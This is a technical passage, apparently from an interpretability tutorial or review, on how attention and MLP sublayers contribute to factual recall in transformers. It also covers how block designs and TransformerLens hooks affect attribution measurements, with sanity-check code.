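An example in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) supports this. They edited GPT-2 XL at layer 17 to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany. Under a logit lens, "Germany" became the top prediction by layer 24. In the unedited model, "South", the start of "South Africa", reached the top only at layer 42. The edit produced the intended answer, but the model did not process the new fact the way it had processed the old one. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports another problem, which is that earlier editing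 methods guided by causal tracing often changed similar but unrelated facts.

The traced layer can change with the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. These are only a few hand-picked cases, but they make it harder to claim that a single layer stores a fact.

Redundancy may explain why so many layers seem suitable. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest sets of layers that could process a subject's name well enough for Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B to answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the state at her name without changing the answer. They then skipped as many earlier layers as possible,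 filling the gaps with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates.

Most facts needed several layers, often not next to each other. Most also had at least one alternative set of layers, usually deeper and longer than the first. This fits Meng and colleagues' finding that restoring single writes had little effect, and suggests that editing can succeed at any necessary step, whether or not the fact is stored there. The experiment cannot divide credit between attention and the MLPs, because each step runs a whole layer.

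### Enrichment at the subject, extraction at the end

Attention and MLPs can both be essential if they do different work at different positions. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) separates recall into two stages in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, which runs the attention and MLP sublayers of each block in parallel. In the first stage, called enrichment, the model adds information about the subject at the end of the subject's name. In the second, called extraction, it selects the requested attribute at the end of the prompt.

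Attention knockout tests when information reaches the end of the prompt. It sets the attention scores from the last position to the subject's tokens to minus infinity across a range of neighbouring layers, so the softmax gives those tokens zero weight. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information can still travel through an intermediate token or through layers outside the blocked range, so a small drop would not have ruled out a connection.

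To measure enrichment, they applied a logit lens to the last subject token and counted how many of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, after removing common words. In the upper layers, the share reached nearly 50%. Averaging the subject's token embeddings gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL, so the embeddings alone did not supply most of this information.

They then zeroed the attention or MLP writes of ten consecutive layers at that position. Zeroing early MLP writes lowered the share of related words by about 88% on average, compared with less than 30% for attention writes. Zeroing also changes the normalization scale and lets later components compensate, but this test supports crediting the MLPs without adding noise to the prompt or restoring anything from another run.

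Attention was more prominent than MLPs in extraction. For 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention write at the last position had the model's answer as its top word when projected onto the vocabulary, compared with 31.3% for MLP writes. This test ignores the size of a write, so it shows how often each kind of sublayer ranked the answer first, not how much each contributed to the logit.

Attention made the answer more prominent, raising it from an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject's state to first in the attention write. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues also found a head whose weights mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. Some factual associations may therefore be in attention weights as well as in the MLPs.

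Because of this division, measuring writes at the end of the prompt tends to favour attention, even if the fact depends on MLPs at the subject's name. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar account as the canonical picture, to which later work has added several mechanisms whose contributions combine.

### Qwen and DeepSeek models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested whether the account holds beyond GPT models. They studied 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly answered prompts for each model. They applied three interventions at the last subject token: noise and restoration, path severing, and zeroing.

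In the restoration test, the early MLPs had the largest effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2-1B. In Qwen 2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, the earliest attention layers stood out instead. Choe and colleagues conclude that early attention contributes more than the MLPs to recall in Qwen-based models.

Their severed-path results do not support this conclusion. After restoring a state, they held either attention or the MLPs at their corrupted values in the layers where each had the most concentrated effects, and measured how much of the recovery disappeared:

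| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, Qwen looks much like Llama, and attention matters most in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention because information can bypass the severed layers. A simpler reason is that, as in the original control, the restored state already contains what earlier attention layers wrote. Attention can therefore score highly in the restoration test and near zero in the severing test.

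Choe and colleagues rely more on their third test, in which they zeroed the writes of five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 words were related to the subject. They counted near-synonyms as well as exact matches. Zeroing early attention caused a substantial drop in the Qwen-based models. But it also removes information about the rest of the subject's name, and without that information a model may fail to identify the subject even if the MLPs store every fact about it. The drop therefore shows that recall needs early attention, but it doesn't show that the attention weights hold the facts.

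The contrast between models remained when Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with one-token subjects, so assembling the name does not fully explain it. In these prompts, early attention may copy the token's own identity or add context from before the name. Their experiments do not distinguish these possibilities from factual storage.

The contrast between model families also had exceptions. Early attention contributed to restoration in GPT-2 Large, and zeroing it lowered the count of related words in Llama 3.2-3B. In the larger set of Qwen models, both attention and MLP sublayers contributed to restoration. The results for one 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were inconsistent.

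### Architecture, training or method

No single architectural feature explains the difference. Meng and colleagues had already noticed stronger early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and suggested that models with fewer layers must collect the name more quickly. But Choe and colleagues found no clear early-attention effect in the restoration test for GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers. In both Llama and Qwen, groups of heads share keys and values, yet the two models' results differ. MLP size, number of heads and vocabulary size do not separate the two groups of models either.

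The DeepSeek models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of a larger model. They generally kept the restoration pattern of the model they started from, so this later training probably didn't create the difference. The difference could still come from Qwen's architecture, its original training or both. To separate these, researchers would need to train the two architectures on the same data.

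Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, partially replicated this with larger models. They traced facts in Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words using text on both sides. One diffusion model, Dream, started from Qwen2.5's weights. In all four models, the main early site was the early and middle MLPs at the last subject token. Early attention also made a secondary contribution in Qwen and Dream.

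These results support the claim that Qwen and Llama differ, but not the stronger claim that attention outweighs the MLPs in Qwen. Dream's similarity to Qwen suggests that the pattern can persist under a different training objective. Park and Jo also used noise and windows, so their tracing has the same weaknesses as the original. However, they confirmed the location by disabling MLPs and by using a gradient method. They also found that the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced region but did not match it exactly, which is consistent with Hase and colleagues' distinction.

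*Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching and found that, in every language model it tested, both attention and MLPs were active in early layers at the subject's tokens and in middle to late layers at the end of the prompt. This makes a strict division of labour between the two less plausible, but attribution patching's estimates can be poor for some models and sublayers.

In mixture-of-experts models, an MLP layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) found one expert in layer 44 of a Qwen3 model that restored facts better than comparable experts did. In Mixtral, the best candidate did no better than comparable experts. Only the set of experts chosen by the router reproduced the layer's effect, so an MLP layer can deserve credit even when no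 single expert does.

### Claims that survive a change of method

The case for MLPs in enrichment is strong because restoration, severing and zeroing have different weaknesses but all support it. The claim that attention brings the result to the end of the prompt also has a structural basis, since no other component moves information between positions. More precise claims depend on the model, the corruption or the metric:

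| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or limits |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs help turn a subject's name into information about it | restoration, severed paths and zeroing, in several model families | the peak is much weaker with replaced names |
| Attention carries subject information to the end of the prompt | restoration and attention knockout | MLPs at the last position sometimes favour the answer too |
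| Recall is concentrated at the last subject token | restoration measured by probability | the logit difference gives more credit to the middle tokens |
| One layer stores a given fact | successful single-layer edits | edits work at many layers, and the traced layer changes with wording |
| Early attention outweighs the MLPs in Qwen | restoration in some Qwen-based models | severed paths and Park and Jo's tracing favour the MLPs |

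## Block designs and software that change what is measured

The arrangement of a block can change what a component writes and which components can respond to it. If the MLP in the two-coordinate example reads the same state as attention, the output rises from 0.849 to 1.177, although no weight has changed. Interpretability software lets users read and replace vectors at named places in the code, called hooks, but a hook may return a different vector from the one its name suggests.

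### Parallel blocks

GPT-J and Pythia use parallel blocks, in which both sublayers read the state from before the block:

```
post = pre + Attn(Norm(pre)) + MLP(Norm(pre))
```

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* also lists GPT-NeoX, Phi, Cohere, CodeGen and some versions of Falcon. These models have no middle state, so the library has no hook_resid_mid for them.

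In the example, attention still writes (2, 0), but the MLP now reads (1, 1) instead of (3, 1) and writes (0, 1). The final state is (3, 2), its scale is 2.550, and the output is 3 / 2.550 = 1.177. We got the same output earlier with path patching, when we held the MLP at its corrupted write. In a parallel block the same restriction applies by design, because attention cannot act through the MLP of its own block. Removing attention's write lowers the output by 0.544, which is both the direct and the total effect of attention here.

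In a deeper model, attention can still act through the MLPs of later blocks. A path from attention to an MLP therefore spans at least two blocks in Pythia but can fit within one block in Llama. This is one reason not to compare layer numbers directly between the two models.

An analyst can still construct a middle state by adding one write to resid_pre, but the choice of write changes the lens credits:

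| Method | Embedding | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, attention added first | 1.000 | +0.342 | −0.165 |
| Logit lens, MLP added first | 1.000 | +0.544 | −0.368 |
| DLA | 0.392 | 0.784 | 0 |

In a sequential block, lens credits follow the order in which the model computes attention and the MLP. In a parallel block, neither order is more correct, so an analyst using lens credits should report both results or average them. The averages here are +0.443 for attention and −0.266 for the MLP. Direct logit attribution (DLA) doesn't require choosing an order.

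Parallel blocks also change what the first MLP can do. In Pythia, its input is the token embedding alone, so its output depends only on the current token, and any credit it gets is for a token lookup. Pythia therefore has an exact "effective embedding", which researchers had to approximate in GPT-2 by switching off attention.

### Suppressing one kind of write from a given depth

*Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* uses the two separate terms of the parallel equation to compare attention with the MLPs in the 24-block Pythia-410M. The researchers zeroed either all attention writes or all MLP writes from a chosen layer to the end. They recorded where the model's original top token ranked in the new output and how much the entropy changed. Entropy is higher when the model spreads probability over more tokens.

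These are some of the results for the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when", with layers counted from zero:

| First layer suppressed | Rank without attention | Rank without MLPs | Entropy change without attention | Entropy change without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 | 4.17 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 7 | 29 | 0.03 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 | 0.09 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
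| 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.56 | 5.03 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 4.53 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

The researchers suggest that the choice of the next token depends more directly on the MLPs. For this prompt, the ranks support this claim only when suppression starts in the first few layers. When suppression starts at layer 12 or 16, the original token ranks higher without the MLPs than without attention.

The MLPs more consistently have the larger effect on entropy, with layer 0 the only exception among the starting layers reported. For this prompt, the later MLPs therefore seem to affect the model's confidence more than they affect which token it ranks first. The confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium show one way this could happen.

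The most dramatic rank, 29,138, also needs careful interpretation. Leaving only the first MLP in place improved the rank to 29. That MLP is a token lookup in Pythia, so suppressing it removes part of the input's representation along with the later processing.

In another experiment, the researchers zeroed attention's writes at every position except the last and examined the predictions at two words in the middle of a prompt. At "recognition", the entropy change fell from 7.8 when suppression began at layer 1 to 0.2 when it began at layer 23. At "symbolic", the change stayed above 2 when suppression began anywhere from layer 7 to layer 13, then fell to 0.1 by layer 23. Their other measure, the gap between the top two logits, could stay almost the same when entropy changed substantially. Suppression from layer 0 changed that gap by only 0.008 at "symbolic", while entropy changed by 3.8.

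They interpret the shrinking effects as evidence that attention first settles the general direction of the prediction and MLPs then refine it. But a later start removes fewer writes, so the effect would tend to shrink even if attention mattered equally in every layer. Suppressing the same number of layers at each depth would be a better test. They present detailed results for only two prompts and one model, and they acknowledge that zeroing writes may produce states the model doesn't normally encounter.

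### Normalizing the running sum

The original 2017 transformer and BERT use a post-norm block, which normalizes the running sum after each addition:

```
mid  = Norm(pre + Attn(pre))
post = Norm(mid + MLP(mid))
```

The states are then no longer plain sums of writes. In the two-coordinate example, the embedding and attention add up to (3, 1), and dividing by the scale of 2.236 gives (1.342, 0.447). The MLP copies the first coordinate into the second, so it writes (0, 1.342). Adding this write and dividing by the new scale of 1.581 gives a final state of (0.849, 1.131). The three raw writes add up to (3, 2.342), which is not a state at any point in the model.

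An exact sum is still possible if the analyst divides each write by every scale that the model applied after it. Let c_k be the write of sublayer k, and s_k the scale of the normalization that follows. Leaving out learned weights and biases, and assuming RMSNorm, the final state after K sublayers is

```
final = embedding / (s_1 · … · s_K) + Σ_k c_k / (s_k · … · s_K)
```

In the example, the embedding and attention go through both divisions, so their contributions are (0.283, 0.283) and (0.566, 0). The MLP's write goes through only the second, so its contribution is (0, 0.849). The three contributions add up to the final state, apart from rounding.

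In a post-norm model, earlier writes go through more divisions, which can make their direct contributions very small. If every write were perpendicular to the state it joins and equal to it in length, each normalization would divide by about √2, and after 24 sublayers the embedding's direct contribution would shrink to 1/4,096 of its original size. This is only an illustration, because real writes overlap with the state and learned weights can reverse some of the shrinkage. But it shows why a small direct contribution from an early component is a poor guide to its total effect.

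### Normalizing each write

Gemma 2 normalizes a sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, as well as normalizing the sublayer's input:

```
mid  = pre + OutNorm(Attn(InNorm(pre)))
post = mid + OutNorm(MLP(InNorm(mid)))
```

The Gemma 2 code in MaxText, Google's library for training language models, follows this order. OLMo 2 leaves out the input normalization and keeps the output normalization. TransformerLens labels this design "post-norm" in its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo2 module*, but it differs from BERT's because OLMo 2 never rescales the running sum inside its blocks. Its states therefore remain exact sums of the vectors added to them.

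The write is the normalized vector, and its length can differ greatly from that of the sublayer's raw output. If the learned weights are all 1, raw attention outputs of (0.02, 0), (2, 0) and (200, 0) all normalize to (1.414, 0). An analyst who measures the raw outputs would rank them very differently, although the model adds the same vector each time.

To divide DLA among the heads of an attention layer, the analyst must apply the layer's output scale to each head. If o_h is the raw output of head h, γ_out the learned weights of the output normalization, s_out its scale and s the final scale, the head's share is

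```
DLA(h) = w · (γ_out ⊙ o_h) / (s_out · s)
```

Every head in a layer affects s_out, so ablating one head changes what the others write to the residual stream. Suppose one head's raw output is (3, 0) and another's is (0, 4). Their sum has a scale of 3.536, so the first head contributes 0.849 along the first coordinate. Ablating the second head lowers the scale to 2.121 and raises the first head's contribution to 1.414. This would look like self-repair, although the first head's own computation is unchanged and no later component has responded.

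The same module name can also refer to different points in different models. In Hugging Face's code, which most researchers use to run open models, Llama-style models have a module called post_attention_layernorm just before the MLP. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* maps it to ln2, the library's usual name for the MLP's input normalization. In OLMo 2, the module with the same name normalizes attention's output, and the library maps it to ln1. Its input is therefore resid_mid in Llama and attention's raw output in OLMo 2.

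### More than one stream

Some designs give each token several residual vectors instead of one. ByteDance researchers introduced one such design, hyper-connections, in 2024. Let X be a stack of n streams. Before each sublayer F, the model combines the streams into a single input. It then mixes the streams with one another and distributes the sublayer's output among them:

```
X_new = H · X + b · F(a · X)
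```

Here a contains the weights that form the input, b contains the weights that distribute the output, and H is the matrix that mixes the streams. In an ordinary residual stream, n, a, b and H all equal 1.

Subtracting one stack from the next no longer gives just the sublayer's write, because mixing has also moved older content. To find what a write contributes to the final stack, the analyst must multiply it by its weights in b and by every later mixing matrix. If the model computes the weights from the current input, DLA must hold them constant, as recursive methods do with attention weights.

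DeepSeek's version of hyper-connections constrains H so that its entries are nonnegative and every row and column adds up to 1. The column constraint has a useful consequence for attribution. Suppose a write enters the first of two streams and a later layer mixes them with

```
H = | 0.7  0.3 |
    | 0.3  0.7 |
```

The first stream keeps 70% of the write and the second receives 30%, so the total across the streams does not change. In any such model, the sum of the streams is an ordinary residual sum in which each write has a weight equal to the sum of its entries in b. DLA therefore needs no mixing matrices if the model adds the streams before its final normalization. An analyst who examined only the first stream would miss 30% of the write in this example.

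Moonshot's attention residuals replace the running sum with a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs. Each layer computes its own weights for these outputs, much as an attention head computes weights over tokens. The same output can therefore make up a large share of one layer's input and almost none of the next layer's. To calculate DLA, the analyst needs the weights used at the model's final output. To use a logit lens, the analyst has to choose which average to decode, because no single stream passes from layer to layer.

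Gemma 3n, a small model that Google released in 2025, uses another multi-stream design, AltUp (alternating updates). TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.altup_block module* describes how the library handles it. The hooks at the start and end of a block carry the full stack of streams, while hook_resid_pre and hook_resid_post contain only the active stream, which has the shape of an ordinary residual state. When a user patches the active stream, the library writes the new value back into the stack but leaves the other streams unchanged, so the patch replaces less than a state patch in GPT-2 does.

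### States, writes and scales in TransformerLens

According to the source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), accumulated_resid returns 13 states for GPT-2 small by default: resid_pre for each of the 12 blocks, plus the final state. Setting incl_mid to true adds the 12 middle states. For the same model, decompose_resid returns all 26 terms of the residual sum.

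The default can leave out information needed to assign credit. An example in the documentation applies a logit lens to "Why did the chicken cross the" in a tiny eight-layer model and prints the rank of "road". Counting layers and ranks from zero, the rank is 78 before layer 6, 387 before layer 7 and 6 at the end. Layer 6 made the prediction worse, but without the middle state we can't tell whether it was attention or the MLP.

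The functions also differ in how they normalize. If the user asks accumulated_resid for all the states and sets apply_ln to true, it computes a new scale for each state, as the logit lens requires. The DLA function, logit_attrs, divides everything by the stored scale of the final state. Three combinations produce something else:

- *Stopping early.* If the user asks for states only up to layer 6, accumulated_resid divides them all by the stored scale at the input to layer 6. The results are not logit lens readings.
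- *Passing states to logit_attrs.* This divides every state by the final scale, so the results are not lens readings either.
- *Normalizing twice.* If the user sets apply_ln to true and then calls logit_attrs, the code divides by a scale both times. Attention's DLA in the example falls from 0.566 to 0.160.

With mlp_input set to true, decompose_resid is supposed to return the writes that make up an MLP's input. The code includes the attention write of the same layer without checking whether the MLP reads it. In Pythia, which uses parallel blocks, the MLP does not, so the returned writes don't add up to the MLP's actual input.

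The library's own DLA example credits attention with a score that belongs to the token embedding. It uses the same chicken prompt, looks for the component that contributes most to "road", and prints the attention write of layer 3. The scores form a grid of ten components by seven token positions. The example finds the index of the largest score in the flattened grid, which is 5, and uses it to look up a component's name. But the first seven entries of the flattened grid all belong to the token embedding, and entry 5 is the embedding's score at the word "cross". Selecting the final token position before looking for the maximum would fix this.

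Finer decompositions also need labels, because get_full_resid_decomposition, which splits the stream into heads and neurons, puts the embeddings near the end, while decompose_resid puts them first. The pieces add up to the state only if the user includes the row of accumulated biases.

### One hook name, several vectors

Version 3 of TransformerLens introduced TransformerBridge, which wraps the original Hugging Face model instead of reimplementing it. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists two older names for the hook attn.hook_out. One entry describes the hook as the residual stream after attention and gives the old name hook_resid_mid, while another gives the old name hook_attn_out. These entries cannot both be right, because hook_resid_mid refers to the residual stream itself and hook_attn_out refers to what attention adds to it.

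The alias table in the library's code settles the question for ordinary sequential blocks by mapping hook_attn_out to attn.hook_out, the output of attention, and hook_resid_mid to ln2.hook_in, the input to the second normalization. In the two-coordinate example, attn.hook_out returns (2, 0) and hook_resid_mid returns (3, 1). A user who followed the incorrect entry would get a logit-lens value of 1.414 instead of 1.342. A patching experiment might not expose the mistake, because restoring either vector in the example scores 100%.

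The same hook can also return different vectors in different architectures:

| Hook | Llama | OLMo 2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| attn.hook_out | attention's write | attention's output before normalization | attention's write |
| ln2.hook_in | resid_mid | the MLP's output before normalization | resid_pre |
| mlp.hook_in | normalized resid_mid | resid_mid | normalized resid_pre |

Because of this, the library must redirect some of its aliases. In OLMo 2, hook_resid_mid points to mlp.hook_in, because the default alias would return the MLP's raw output under the name of the state before the MLP. RecreationalMath proposed a test to check this redirect in *Add Olmo2 architecture adapter tests*. Blocks can similarly redirect hook_attn_out to the output of the normalization after attention. Users should check this for each model, because the default returns the vector before normalization.

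Two other names need checking. The model structure page lists both the normalized vector and the normalization scale as old names for the output of ln1. A scale should have one number per token, while a normalized vector has one per coordinate, so the user can tell which one they have by its shape. The page also lists attn.hook_result as one vector per token, but in the older interface that name meant a separate vector for each head. The June 2026 code discards the combined version and recomputes the heads' outputs when needed.

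### Raw and processed weights

When the older interface, HookedTransformer, loaded a model, it folded the learned parts of each normalization into neighbouring matrices, as Elhage and colleagues do, and centred the unembedding and the weights that write to the stream. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, TransformerBridge keeps the original weights unless the user calls enable_compatibility_mode. The guide lists DLA as an analysis that may depend on this step.

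This is because the code that applies a stored scale subtracts the mean where necessary and divides by the scale, but does not multiply by the learned weights, which should already be folded into the unembedding. Suppose the final normalization in the two-coordinate example had learned weights of (2, 1). The logit difference would be 1.697, but the same calculation with an unfolded unembedding would give 0.849. The error can differ between components because each coordinate has its own learned weight, so it can change which component gets the most credit.

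Centring changes the internal vectors but not the model's predictions. In a LayerNorm model, the library can subtract the mean from every vector that a component writes, because each LayerNorm would subtract it anyway. For example, a write of (2, 0) becomes (1, −1). Vector lengths and the angles between vectors can differ between two analyses of the same model if only one uses centring. Centring the unembedding subtracts the average logit from every logit, which changes the DLA of a single token but not the DLA of a logit difference.

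### Hidden states from Hugging Face

Researchers who don't use an interpretability library often ask a Hugging Face model for its hidden states. For a model with 12 blocks, such as GPT-2 small, the result has 13 entries:

| Entry | Vector |
|---|---|
| 0 | resid_pre of block 0 |
| 1 to 11 | resid_post of blocks 0 to 10 |
| 12 | resid_post of block 11, after the final normalization |

If we count blocks from zero, entry 5 is therefore both the output of block 4 and the input to block 5. A paper that reports an effect "at layer 5" could mean either block. None of the entries is a middle state.

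The main pitfall is that the last entry already includes the final normalization in GPT-2 and Llama, so subtracting entry 11 from entry 12 does not give the last block's write. In the two-coordinate example, the last entry would be (0.849, 1.131) instead of (3, 4). If we subtracted the embedding, (1, 1), the block would appear to have written (−0.151, 0.131), when it actually wrote (2, 3).

A lens that applies the final normalization to every entry normalizes the last one twice. This does no harm if the learned weights are all 1, because the vector already has a scale of 1. Otherwise, the second normalization applies the weights again, and the lens no longer matches the model's output. Researchers can get the final state before normalization by adding a hook to the input of the final normalization.

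### Checks to run before attributing anything

For a sequential model in TransformerLens, a few lines of code catch most of these mistakes. Here, compare stands for any function that prints the largest difference between two arrays:

```
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)

for l in range(model.cfg.n_layers):
    pre  = cache["resid_pre", l]
    mid  = cache["resid_mid", l]
    post = cache["resid_post", l]
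    compare(mid - pre,  cache["attn_out", l])
    compare(post - mid, cache["mlp_out", l])

final = cache["resid_post", -1]
compare(cache.decompose_resid().sum(dim=0), final)
compare(model.unembed(model.ln_final(final)), logits)
```

The comparisons inside the loop test whether neighbouring states differ by exactly the write between them. They fail if attn_out is captured before an output normalization, or if a hook named resid_mid returns attention's write rather than the state. For parallel blocks, the correct test is whether post minus pre equals the sum of the two writes.

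The next comparison tests whether the embeddings and writes add up to the final residual state. It fails if the sum omits a bias, a position embedding or token information that enters at later layers. It also fails for post-norm models unless the analyst applies the later scales, and for hyper-connections unless the analyst applies the mixing weights.

Small mismatches between a write and the change in the state are normal, and low-precision numbers can make them large. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, representable numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. If one coordinate of the state is 300 and a write adds 0.5, the result rounds back to 300, so the difference between the states is zero in that coordinate even though the write is not. Repeating the check in 32-bit precision helps show whether a mismatch comes from rounding or a misplaced hook.

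*The last lens reading.* A lens at the last point should reproduce the model's logits, because no later writes are missing. This comparison catches a final normalization applied twice, missing learned weights and a missing unembedding bias. It also fails for Gemma 2, which passes its logits through a function that keeps them between −30 and 30:

```
capped logit = 30 · tanh(logit / 30)
```

Gemma 2's cap changes logits of 20 and 18 to about 17.5 and 16.1, so their difference shrinks from 2 to about 1.4. DLA in Gemma 2 therefore adds up to the logit difference before the cap. The analyst should compare the total with that value and say whether the results explain the difference before or after the cap.

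*Patching a run with itself.* Replacing an activation with its own stored value should leave the output unchanged. If it doesn't, the code may be using the wrong position or shape, or the two runs may differ for another reason. But a patch that never takes effect also passes this test, so the experimenter should also replace the activation with zeros and confirm that the output changes.

*Patching in a whole state.* To test whether the hook holds the complete state, which neither of those patches shows, the experimenter can run two prompts of the same length and copy the state at every position from the first run into the second. In GPT-2 or Llama, this should reproduce the first run's logits, apart from rounding. In Gemma 3n, copying only the active stream leaves the second run's content in the other streams. The smallest Gemma 4 models also add token information at each layer, so the second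 prompt's tokens would still influence the later blocks even after a complete copy of the residual stream.
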